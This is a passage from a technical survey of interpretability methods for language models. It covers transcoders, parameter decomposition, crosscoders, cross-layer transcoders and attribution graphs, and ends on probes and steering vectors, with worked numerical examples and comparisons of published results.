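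Other researchers had suggested transcoders earlier, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to evaluate them thoroughly. They tested GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active latents, transcoders preserved the model's ability to predict text as well as SAEs did, or better. However, they trained both with a learning rate chosen for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They also examined 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which method had produced them, and found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. That difference is too small to show that either method is better. But 16 of those 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder latents.

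### A direct comparison and the skip transcoder

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage. They used the TopK rule instead of an L1 penalty and trained each model on 8 billion tokens. They also added a path that carries the input straight to the output through a single matrix:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

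A skip transcoder is a transcoder with an added matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output. With 32 active latents, an ordinary transcoder responds to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while an MLP can respond along many more. The matrix handles the part of the MLP's response to these changes that is the same for every input, so the latents only have to represent the rest.

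They scored the latents with a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used for neurons. They based each description on 40 examples and tested it on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. The table gives the accuracy and the rise in the model's loss when the sparse code replaced an MLP's output. Each method had 32 active latents.

| Model | Latents | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
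|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip path accounts for much of the improvement in loss. On Pythia 160M, a transcoder without it scored 78.7% for accuracy but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. The accuracy scores cover only the latents, and nobody had described what W_skip does, so a skip transcoder moves some of the computation into an unexplained part. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work. They also found that transcoders suffer from absorption as much as SAEs do, which is unsurprising because the sparsity pressure is the same.

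### Operations as the unit

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well but describe the computation in a needlessly complicated way. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that transcoders had broken addition into a lookup table, with separate latents for cases such as 6 + 9, where the sum ends in 5. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so one simple operation could compute many sums.

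Suppose a model places the last digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 3 is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which is multiplication by the matrix (a semicolon separates its rows)

R = [cos 108°, −sin 108°; sin 108°, cos 108°] = [−0.31, −0.95; 0.95, −0.31]

The digit 2 is at 72 degrees, or (0.31, 0.95). Multiplying by R gives (−1, 0), which is at 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same matrix takes 9 to 2. A lookup table needs 100 entries to cover every pair of digits, while ten rotations would be enough.

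A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) uses such operations as its parts:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The factor φ(e_t · x − b_t) is a gate that is zero for most transforms on any one token. In the example, the gate for "add 3" would open when the second number ends in 3. The product U_t V_t is the transform, and keeping U_t and V_t narrow limits the number of parameters. As with a transcoder, training pushes f(x) to match the MLP's output with few gates open.

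Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the same number of active parts, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Counting active parts favors MOLTs, because one transform can act on up to 512 dimensions, while a transcoder latent writes along a single direction. But the largest transcoders, with about 10 million latents, were hardly improving any more, so the lookup-table approach still seems inefficient.

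They also compared Jacobians on a different model, which had 18 layers. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian considerably better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders matched it worse than smaller ones.

It is easier to describe when a transform is active than what it does. One gate opened on full stops and another on Spanish text, but when the researchers tried to interpret the transforms by finding which SAE features they connected most strongly, the results were hard to understand. They had more success on individual prompts, though some transforms still seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. They present the method as unfinished. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) develops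 a closely related method whose transforms can act on every dimension but share parameters with each other.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders and MOLTs are separate functions trained to imitate a layer, while parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components are chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. For example, the matrix [2, 0; 0, 3] is the sum of [2, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 3]. On the input (1, 0), deleting the second component does not change the output.

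A weight matrix can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing a split. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that the components sum to the original weights, that only a few matter on any given input, that the rest can be removed in any combination without much effect on the output, and that each component is simple.

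The earliest version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input. It kept the k most important components, trained them to reproduce the network's output on their own, and penalised components that involved more of the network than necessary. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, so the method worked only on very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used much smaller components, each lying within a single weight matrix and formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector. A second network predicts which components matter for an input, and training scales down the others by random amounts.

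Together, these methods recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that operated on features in superposition and some that needed several dimensions. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic version to transformers and tested it on a toy model of induction, in which a transformer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The method recovered the expected two-step circuit.

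Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete small language model with a method they call VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of components u_c v_cᵀ, plus a small remainder, and assigns each component an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each token. During training, the network runs on altered weights

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

and must still give nearly the same output. A component with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. VPD picks some of the values m_c at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. This is stricter than deleting all the unimportant components together. If two components add 5 and −5 to the same output, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one does, so VPD has to count both as important.

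The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. When the model ran with only the components that had any importance on a given token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The model had about the same loss after 12% of its training, so the components leave out a good deal of what it learned. The output was fairly stable when the search for damaging values ran for 20 steps, but changed completely after 160 steps. The researchers say complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they have no exact standard for how much resistance is enough.

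VPD has two advantages over transcoders that do not depend on this standard. First, its components did not split when more were allowed. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens as the limit varied from half to four times the original, while the corresponding number of transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. Second, VPD also applies to attention. One component accounted for much of the tendency of several attention heads to attend to recent tokens, a behavior that analyzing one head at a time would have divided up. VPD also needed fewer active components than transcoders for a given loss, but not when both methods were trained with the same objective.

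Larger models have required a compromise. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained an SAE together with the components and let each SAE latent switch one component on or off. They trained the components to match the output of their own matrix instead of the whole network's. They used this method to decompose all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small and a single matrix in Qwen3-8B.

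In a test on the Qwen matrix, a language model saw four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time with components from Cao and colleagues' method, 22% with VPD's, and 60% with those from a transcoder-like version. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Cao and colleagues' method scales, but it lacks the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, which they dropped because it gave mixed or worse results. Of the constraints, that one most directly tests whether the components match the network's own mechanism.

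### When the replacement takes another route

Different algorithms can give the same output, so a transcoder could predict an MLP's output by a method the MLP doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this risk is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE is meant only to show what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder is meant to show how the layer computes its output. A transcoder that uses the wrong method may also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

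Olah demonstrated the problem on a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the correct latents, two for each entry. When Olah made 5% of the training inputs the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder also learned a latent that responds to p as a whole and outputs p, even though the original layer does not treat p differently from other inputs. Using one latent for p instead of three makes the code sparser.

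Such a latent could have the form p × ReLU(p · x − 2). When x = p, it gives p × ReLU(3 − 2) = p, which is correct. But if the second entry of x falls from 1 to 0.5, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the true answer is (1, 0.5, 1). The change has altered the first and third outputs, which should not depend on the second input. Other latents might correct the error, but the transcoder can fit the training data without this correction.

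The best evidence from language models comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents that closely match a single MLP neuron in both their encoder and decoder directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like latents made up 58% to 83% of all latent activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron-like latents alone had the same similarity, while all the other latents together had a similarity of about 0.05.

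The other latents were also less reproducible. Two transcoders with about a million latents each, trained from different seeds, had only about 22,000 in common, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately). Many of the remaining latents had stayed close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction, they preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems not to affect the model's behaviour.

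These results don't show that all the other latents are false. The researchers looked for latents that respond to particular two-word phrases and found one in the transcoder for about 76% of the phrases, but they found almost no neurons that did the same. The transcoder also separated "red" from the other meanings of three polysemantic neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses these features. The Jacobian is also an imperfect test. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large part for that feature and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition. A good explanation would leave out the small parts, so it would not match the Jacobian perfectly.

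Olah also points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the real network's computation, because it has to match the network after every layer. If two sorting programs had identical memory after every step, they would probably be the same program. Divergence gets worse when a method relaxes this constraint. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network that computes two intermediate answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. A cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to later layers as well as their own, reproduced every output without using any latents in the second layer, and so left out a real step.

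*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests this more directly, using a small language model whose parts are known. The model was trained on children's stories, and each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 are active on each token. The paper gives a transcoder and an SAE the same numbers of latents and active latents, then compares the directions they learn with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This supports using a transcoder instead of an SAE to study an MLP. But the transcoder's match was far from perfect, even though the MLP had almost exactly the form of a transcoder.

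Researchers have also tried to correct the problem during training. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

which can be estimated cheaply by comparing how the two layers respond to random small changes. In the toy model it removed the latent for p, though some of the correct latents remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty by adding latents with large weights that are barely active. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started training with the encoder pointing along neuron directions. The share of latents whose encoder stayed close to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little effect on reconstruction. This ties the dictionary to real parts of the model, but it also makes the transcoder more like the neurons it was meant to improve on.

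## Combining several layers into one compact code

SAEs and transcoders usually cover one layer each. But each transformer layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of what was already there. If layer 1 writes a feature for Copenhagen, that feature may still be present at layers 2, 3 and 4. A separate dictionary for each layer then has to learn it again, and a researcher tracing a circuit finds the same concept several times.

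Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured this overlap with affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. These maps can copy, stretch or rotate a feature, but they cannot perform the nonlinear part of a layer's computation. In Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, affine maps from an earlier layer predicted a large fraction of the variance in a later one. In Gemma, this fraction fell as the layers got further apart. The overlap may also grow with model size. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that activations at adjacent layers point in more similar directions in larger models.

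Researchers can remove some of the duplication while keeping a separate SAE for each layer. Poduval and colleagues trained each later SAE only on what the affine map failed to predict:

r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

Suppose the earlier activation is (2, 1), A multiplies it by 1.1, and c is zero. The map then predicts that the later activation is (2.2, 1.1). If it is actually (2.2, 2.1), the SAE only has to describe the difference, (0, 1). Temporal Feature Analysis, described above, does something similar with earlier tokens instead of earlier layers.

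On Pythia, these SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but their decoder directions overlapped less. Their advantage was clearer when the researchers replaced between four and seven layers of Gemma at once. The loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. Even a rise of 0.74 roughly halves the model's typical probability for the correct next token, so neither set of SAEs was an adequate substitute for the model. Ordinary SAEs also did better on Pythia when very few latents were active, and they were usually better at removing a misleading cue without harming the information a classifier needed.

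### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues went further and trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream of every layer. If x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, then, leaving out the bias terms,

z_ℓ = TopK(W_enc x_ℓ)

x̂_ℓ = W_dec z_ℓ

The weights are the same for every layer, and training treats activations from different layers as separate examples. Each code describes only one layer, so a token in a 12-layer model still has 12 codes. Sharing the weights saves dictionary entries, because a concept that keeps the same direction from layer to layer needs only one.

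The researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia 70M and 160M, and the SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs did. Across a billion tokens, many latents were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, and a latent could be active at different layers on different prompts. This is surprising if the residual stream simply carries features forward. The TopK rule may be part of the reason, because a feature that keeps its strength while others grow eventually drops out of the top k.

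The design assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. Shone and Dunlap's experiments give this some support, since neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers. But if a feature's direction rotates gradually from layer to layer, a shared dictionary needs several entries for that feature.

### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE also trains one SAE on several layers, but a learned router picks only one layer's activation to encode for each token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a RouteSAE and found that the router picked the same layer 99.4% of the time, which made it almost an ordinary single-layer SAE. The paper attributes this to RouteSAE's training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction rather than relevance to the model's prediction.

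Their own method, ScopeSAE, picks the layer that seems to matter most to the next token. It gives each layer a score

s_ℓ = g_ℓ · h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation and g_ℓ is the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to it. The score estimates how far the log-probability would fall if h_ℓ became zero. If one layer has g = (0.2, −0.1) and h = (3, 1), its score is 0.5. If another has g = (0.1, 0.3) and h = (1, 1), its score is 0.4, so ScopeSAE picks the first. The method also standardises the scores across layers, with the aim of stopping layers with large gradients from dominating. But this subtracts the same number from every score and divides them all by the same positive number, so it cannot change which layer wins.

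Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 64 of 16,384 latents active. The baseline was a TopK SAE trained only on layer 11.

| Measure | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's loss | −0.20 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Divergence from the original predictions | 495 | 83 | 109 |
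| Interpretable latents found | 5,319 | 2,784 | 2,916 |
| Interpretability score, from 1 to 5 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 4.15 |

The model predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own activations. The gain was about the same when the researchers used the model's own top prediction, instead of the correct next token, to help choose the layer, so access to the correct token doesn't seem to explain it. They argue that the sparse code discards parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. When they added those parts back, the loss rose by 0.33.

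However, an explanation of the model should match its original predictions, even when different ones would be better. ScopeSAE's output diverged from the original about six times as much as RouteSAE's. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original predictions, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared. ScopeSAE may therefore be more useful for finding and editing features than for reproducing the model's computation. In steering tests, it was the only method whose latents moved responses in the expected direction in all four conditions. Amplifying latents associated with helpful answers produced a better response in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 46% for RouteSAE.

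Of 100 ScopeSAE latents the researchers examined, 87 drew all their activations from a single layer. The dictionary seems to work more like several small dictionaries stored together, so its larger number of interpretable latents does not mean that it found many features shared between layers. Some of the extra interpretable latents could come simply from covering several layers.

### Crosscoders

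A crosscoder encodes all the chosen layers together. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of 2,304 dimensions, one sparse code would have to represent 59,904 numbers for each token. Barez and colleagues give the equations as

z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b)

ĥ_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ z + b_ℓ

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (Σ_ℓ ‖dⱼ^ℓ‖)

where dⱼ^ℓ is the direction that latent j writes at layer ℓ. Each latent has its own direction at each layer, so a feature can rotate or grow as it moves through the model and still need only one latent.

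Suppose a crosscoder latent writes (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 2) at layer 2. With strength 3, it reconstructs (3, 0) and (0, 6), and its penalty is 3 × (1 + 2) = 9. Two separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 2, which is also 9. The penalty is therefore the same whether or not the layers share a latent, but a shared latent takes up one dictionary entry instead of two, which leaves room for another feature.

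The equations above describe an acausal crosscoder, whose code can depend on any layer. It can show that a feature is present throughout the model, but its latents can't be steps in the model's computation, because information from layer 20 can't affect layer 5. A causal crosscoder avoids this problem by reconstructing each layer from only that layer and earlier ones.

In either form, a latent has a fixed profile across the layers it writes to. If its direction is twice as long at layer 8 as at layer 3, that ratio is the same for every text. But Lawson and colleagues found that a latent can be active at different layers for different prompts. They had first tried joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned this because a single code would not show where features appear and disappear.

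Massive activations cause the same problem in crosscoders as in SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B. Only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important latents recurred when they changed the random seed. When they removed the dominant direction from both inputs, the proportion rose to between 83% and 93%. Removing a random direction or rescaling the inputs did not help nearly as much. Without this correction, a crosscoder's most important latents can therefore be ones that another run would not find.

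In the experiments on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the crosscoder scored 4.16 for interpretability, about the same as the TopK SAE, but only 8.8% of its latents were active in the test text. An ordinary ReLU SAE used 29% of its latents in the same experiments, so the training set-up may be partly responsible for the low figure.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) joins the layers' computations instead of their activations. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

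a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The latents have to account for everything the MLPs write, while attention stays as it is in the original model. Information flows only forwards, so the result can serve as a step-by-step account of a computation.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter circuits. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an 18-layer research model correctly answers "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer with a separate transcoder for each layer and found a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This repetition may be necessary in the model because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so an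 early feature becomes relatively weaker unless later layers strengthen it.

The sparsity penalty also encourages a CLT to join steps. For each latent it is

λ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder directions for all layers, joined into one long vector. The tanh function rises towards 1 and then levels off, so a strongly active latent costs about the same however many layers it writes to. Take the latent that writes (1, 0) and (0, 2) with strength 3, and set c to 1. The joined vector has length 2.24, so the penalty is λ tanh(6.7), or about λ. Two separate latents would cost λ tanh(3) + λ tanh(6), or about 2λ. Joining them halves the penalty, whether or not the model performs the two steps separately.

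### The cost of connecting every layer

A CLT for L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, because a latent in the first layer writes to all L layers and one in the last layer writes only to its own. If each layer has e × d latents, where d is the width of the residual stream, every one of these matrices has e × d² entries. Barez and colleagues therefore give the total, without biases, as

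parameters = (e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

For Gemma 2 2B, L is 26 and d is 2,304. With e = 32, each matrix has 32 × 2,304², or about 170 million, entries. The CLT has 26 encoders and 351 decoders, for a total of 377 × 170 million, or about 64 billion, parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model itself. A separate transcoder for each layer would need only 52 matrices, or about 9 billion parameters.

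Training a CLT is still feasible. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one of about this size on a billion tokens would take 210 hours on one H100, a graphics processor then standard for AI. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. They also found that with the same amount of training compute, CLTs did as well as separate transcoders or better, because they needed fewer latents. But the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth, so training CLTs for very deep models takes a lot of compute.

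### Replacing the model's MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs by replacing every MLP's output at once with the CLT's prediction. They call the result a replacement model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. Its replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% is not an average over ordinary text. Separate transcoders matched less often, and the model's own neurons, with weak activations set to zero, did worse still.

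Matching the original model's answer half the time is a striking result for a code this sparse, but the replacement still often gives a different answer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. It does this by reusing the original's attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors, and by adding each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant.

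The match is exact because of this construction, so it does not show that the CLT computes the answer in the same way. Suppose an MLP output is 5 and the CLT predicts 4.2. The correction adds 0.8, and the two agree. If a change to the input then lowers the MLP's output to 3 and the CLT's prediction to 3.9, the same correction gives 4.7 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made changes like this in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Separate transcoders gave similar results, though errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones. On this measure, joining the layers did not make the explanation less faithful.

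Once researchers fix the attention patterns and scaling factors, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. They can draw these contributions as an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the right letters in the right positions. Removing the least influential parts typically shrinks a graph about tenfold while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains.

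In a country-and-capital analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. In another example, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt through the CLT's latents, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. The rest came from error terms, which have no explanation. These are single examples, but over a larger set of prompts, switching to a CLT also improved the graphs more than any other change the researchers tried.

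The graphs also predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. This is good evidence that the connections are often real, though any particular path could still be wrong.

The method doesn't explain attention, so it can't account for some behaviour. For example, a model should complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because the word before it was "Aunt". The method also struggles with unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, almost every part of the graph over those words was an error term, so the researchers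 could not trace why the model refused.

A CLT doesn't stop concepts from splitting within a layer either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. Larger CLTs had even more specific latents. The researchers group related latents by hand, so the simplest published diagrams depend partly on their judgement.

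### One symbol between two layers

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, use a much narrower code. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, represents each word at a lower layer by one entry from a list of 400 and uses these entries to predict the activations at a higher layer. It is an extension of vector quantisation, which others had applied to single layers. The encoder changes the lower activation x only slightly:

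z = (1 − α) x + α LN(Wx + b), with α at most 0.5

where LN rescales a vector to a standard size. The method replaces z with a nearby codebook entry e, and a six-layer transformer predicts the higher activation y. The loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 ‖z − e‖²

During training, the method picks at random from the five nearest entries, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used. Choosing one entry from 400 conveys less than 9 bits. But the decoder also receives the original z for every word through a separate attention path, which Garg and colleagues included to carry low-level detail and leave the codebook free for broader concepts. Most of the information can therefore bypass the codebook, so an accurate prediction of the higher layer is weak evidence of how much the codebook captured.

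The tests of the concepts covered film reviews, toxic comments and news topics, using four language models. The ablation test took the word that contributed most to the model's answer, removed the direction of its codebook entry from the representation of the whole sentence, and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in 5 of 12 settings, clustering in 3, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in 2, and two kinds of SAE in 1 each.

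The intervention had its biggest effect on RoBERTa, an older language model, whose accuracy on film reviews fell by 93% to about 6%. The single-layer version produced almost the same fall, so predicting a higher layer added little. The classifier had only two answers to choose from, so erasing the information it used would have left accuracy near 50%. Accuracy of 6% means that the intervention reversed most of its answers.

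The interpretability tests were also less decisive than the headline results suggest. Four language models rated the concepts, and CLVQ-VAE won 66.7% of its pairwise comparisons, while each of the other methods won 44.4%. But the average ratings were close, at 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for the single-layer version, 1.80 for a cross-layer SAE and 1.68 for clustering.

In the human test, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had judged each review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, so people could get useful information from the codes. But the test did not include the single-layer version or an SAE, so it can't show whether using two layers helped.

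The codes may also reflect the model's classification more than the meaning of individual words. In film reviews, the method assigned "entertainment" to one entry in a negative review and to another in a positive one, and almost all the words in each entry came from reviews with the same sentiment. This helps explain a classifier's decision, but a code that mostly separates positive from negative would describe a general-purpose model poorly.

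### Where a computation happens

The designs differ in how much information about individual layers survives.

| Design | What it encodes | What it rebuilds | What it shows about layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Each layer separately | The same layer | Where each latent is active on a given text |
| RouteSAE, ScopeSAE | One chosen layer per token | The same layer | Only the chosen layer |
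| Crosscoder | Several layers together | All of those layers | A fixed profile for each latent |
| CLT | The residual stream at each layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | Where a latent reads, and a fixed profile of where it writes |
| CLVQ-VAE | A lower layer | A higher layer | Nothing about the layers in between |

In the Copenhagen example, if the seven latents in a row only keep a feature strong, replacing them with one simplifies the circuit and loses little. But the separate transcoders also showed the Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then strengthening each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't contain this loop. If the loop exists in the model, the shorter circuit leaves out part of how the model reached its answer. Such shortcuts can occur even when every output is correct, as when a CLT completely bypassed the second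 layer of the hand-built network described earlier.

Cross-layer latents are also awkward to intervene on. Suppose a latent writes to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the change at layer 2 causes the change at layer 3. Adding the latent's direction at both layers counts its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and observing only what happens after it. The size of the effect depends on the layer they choose, and they usually report results for the layer that gives the strongest effect.

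The evidence supports using CLTs to propose circuits, provided researchers then test the important steps in the original model. Separate transcoders are safer for identifying which layer performs a step, because they have to match the model using only the latents at that layer. Crosscoders are better for showing which features persist, and researchers should check their most important latents against a second run.

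A design with fewer parameters might keep some of both advantages. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that linear maps from layer to layer, shared by all latents, could provide most of the benefit of a CLT. Poduval and colleagues fitted affine maps of this kind. For Gemma 2 2B, 25 such maps would have about 130 million parameters, compared with about 55 billion for the extra decoders that distinguish a CLT from separate transcoders. The maps would also show which part of a layer's activation came from earlier layers and which was new.

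## Supervised methods that start from a known concept

Cross-layer transcoders, SAEs and most of the other methods covered so far learn features first, and someone then has to work out what each one means. A researcher who already knows the concept, such as a model's refusal to answer, can instead collect examples with and without it and look for the difference in their activations. Barez and colleagues point out that this removes the need to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty. They also report that probes, the simplest classifiers trained this way, have become a standard way to locate refusal and planted backdoors.

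### Difference-in-means and linear probes

Difference-in-means takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The dot product h · w measures how strongly an activation h expresses the concept. Replacing h with h + αw steers the model towards the concept, and α sets the strength.

A linear probe learns its direction by training a classifier:

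p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training makes −log p small on examples with the concept and −log(1 − p) small on the rest.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) with the concept, and (1, 1) and (3, 3) without it. The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so difference-in-means gives w = (2, 0). The scores are then 6 and 10 with the concept and 2 and 6 without it, so no threshold separates the groups. A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −2 gives p = 0.88 for both activations with the concept and 0.12 for both without it. The probe separates the groups because its weights cancel the variation that both groups share.

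For steering, the advantage is reversed. Adding (2, 0) to the activations without the concept produces (3, 1) and (5, 3), which are exactly the activations with the concept. Adding the probe's direction instead produces (3, −1) and (5, 1). The probe classifies both as positive with 99.8% confidence, but neither matches a real example. This may be why *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, found that probes were among the best detectors but steered poorly.

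A language model can supply the labels. Wu and colleagues used 144 short examples per concept, which cost less than one cent in total. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote those without it, so a direction trained on them could partly reflect the difference between two writing styles. To guard against this, the test set includes extra passages by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in another sense. For example, a test for the financial meaning of "bank" could include passages about river banks.

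### Information that a network does not use

Even a perfect detector may read something that has no effect on the network's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network receives a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

One can read x equally well from h₁ and h₃, but only h₃ affects the output, because the weight on h₁ is zero. Comparing detection accuracy can't reveal this difference, so one has to change each unit and measure the effect on y.

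### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to learn a single direction for both detection and steering. For each token i in a passage, it computes a latent from a direction w of length 1:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

It then averages the k largest latents in the passage and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

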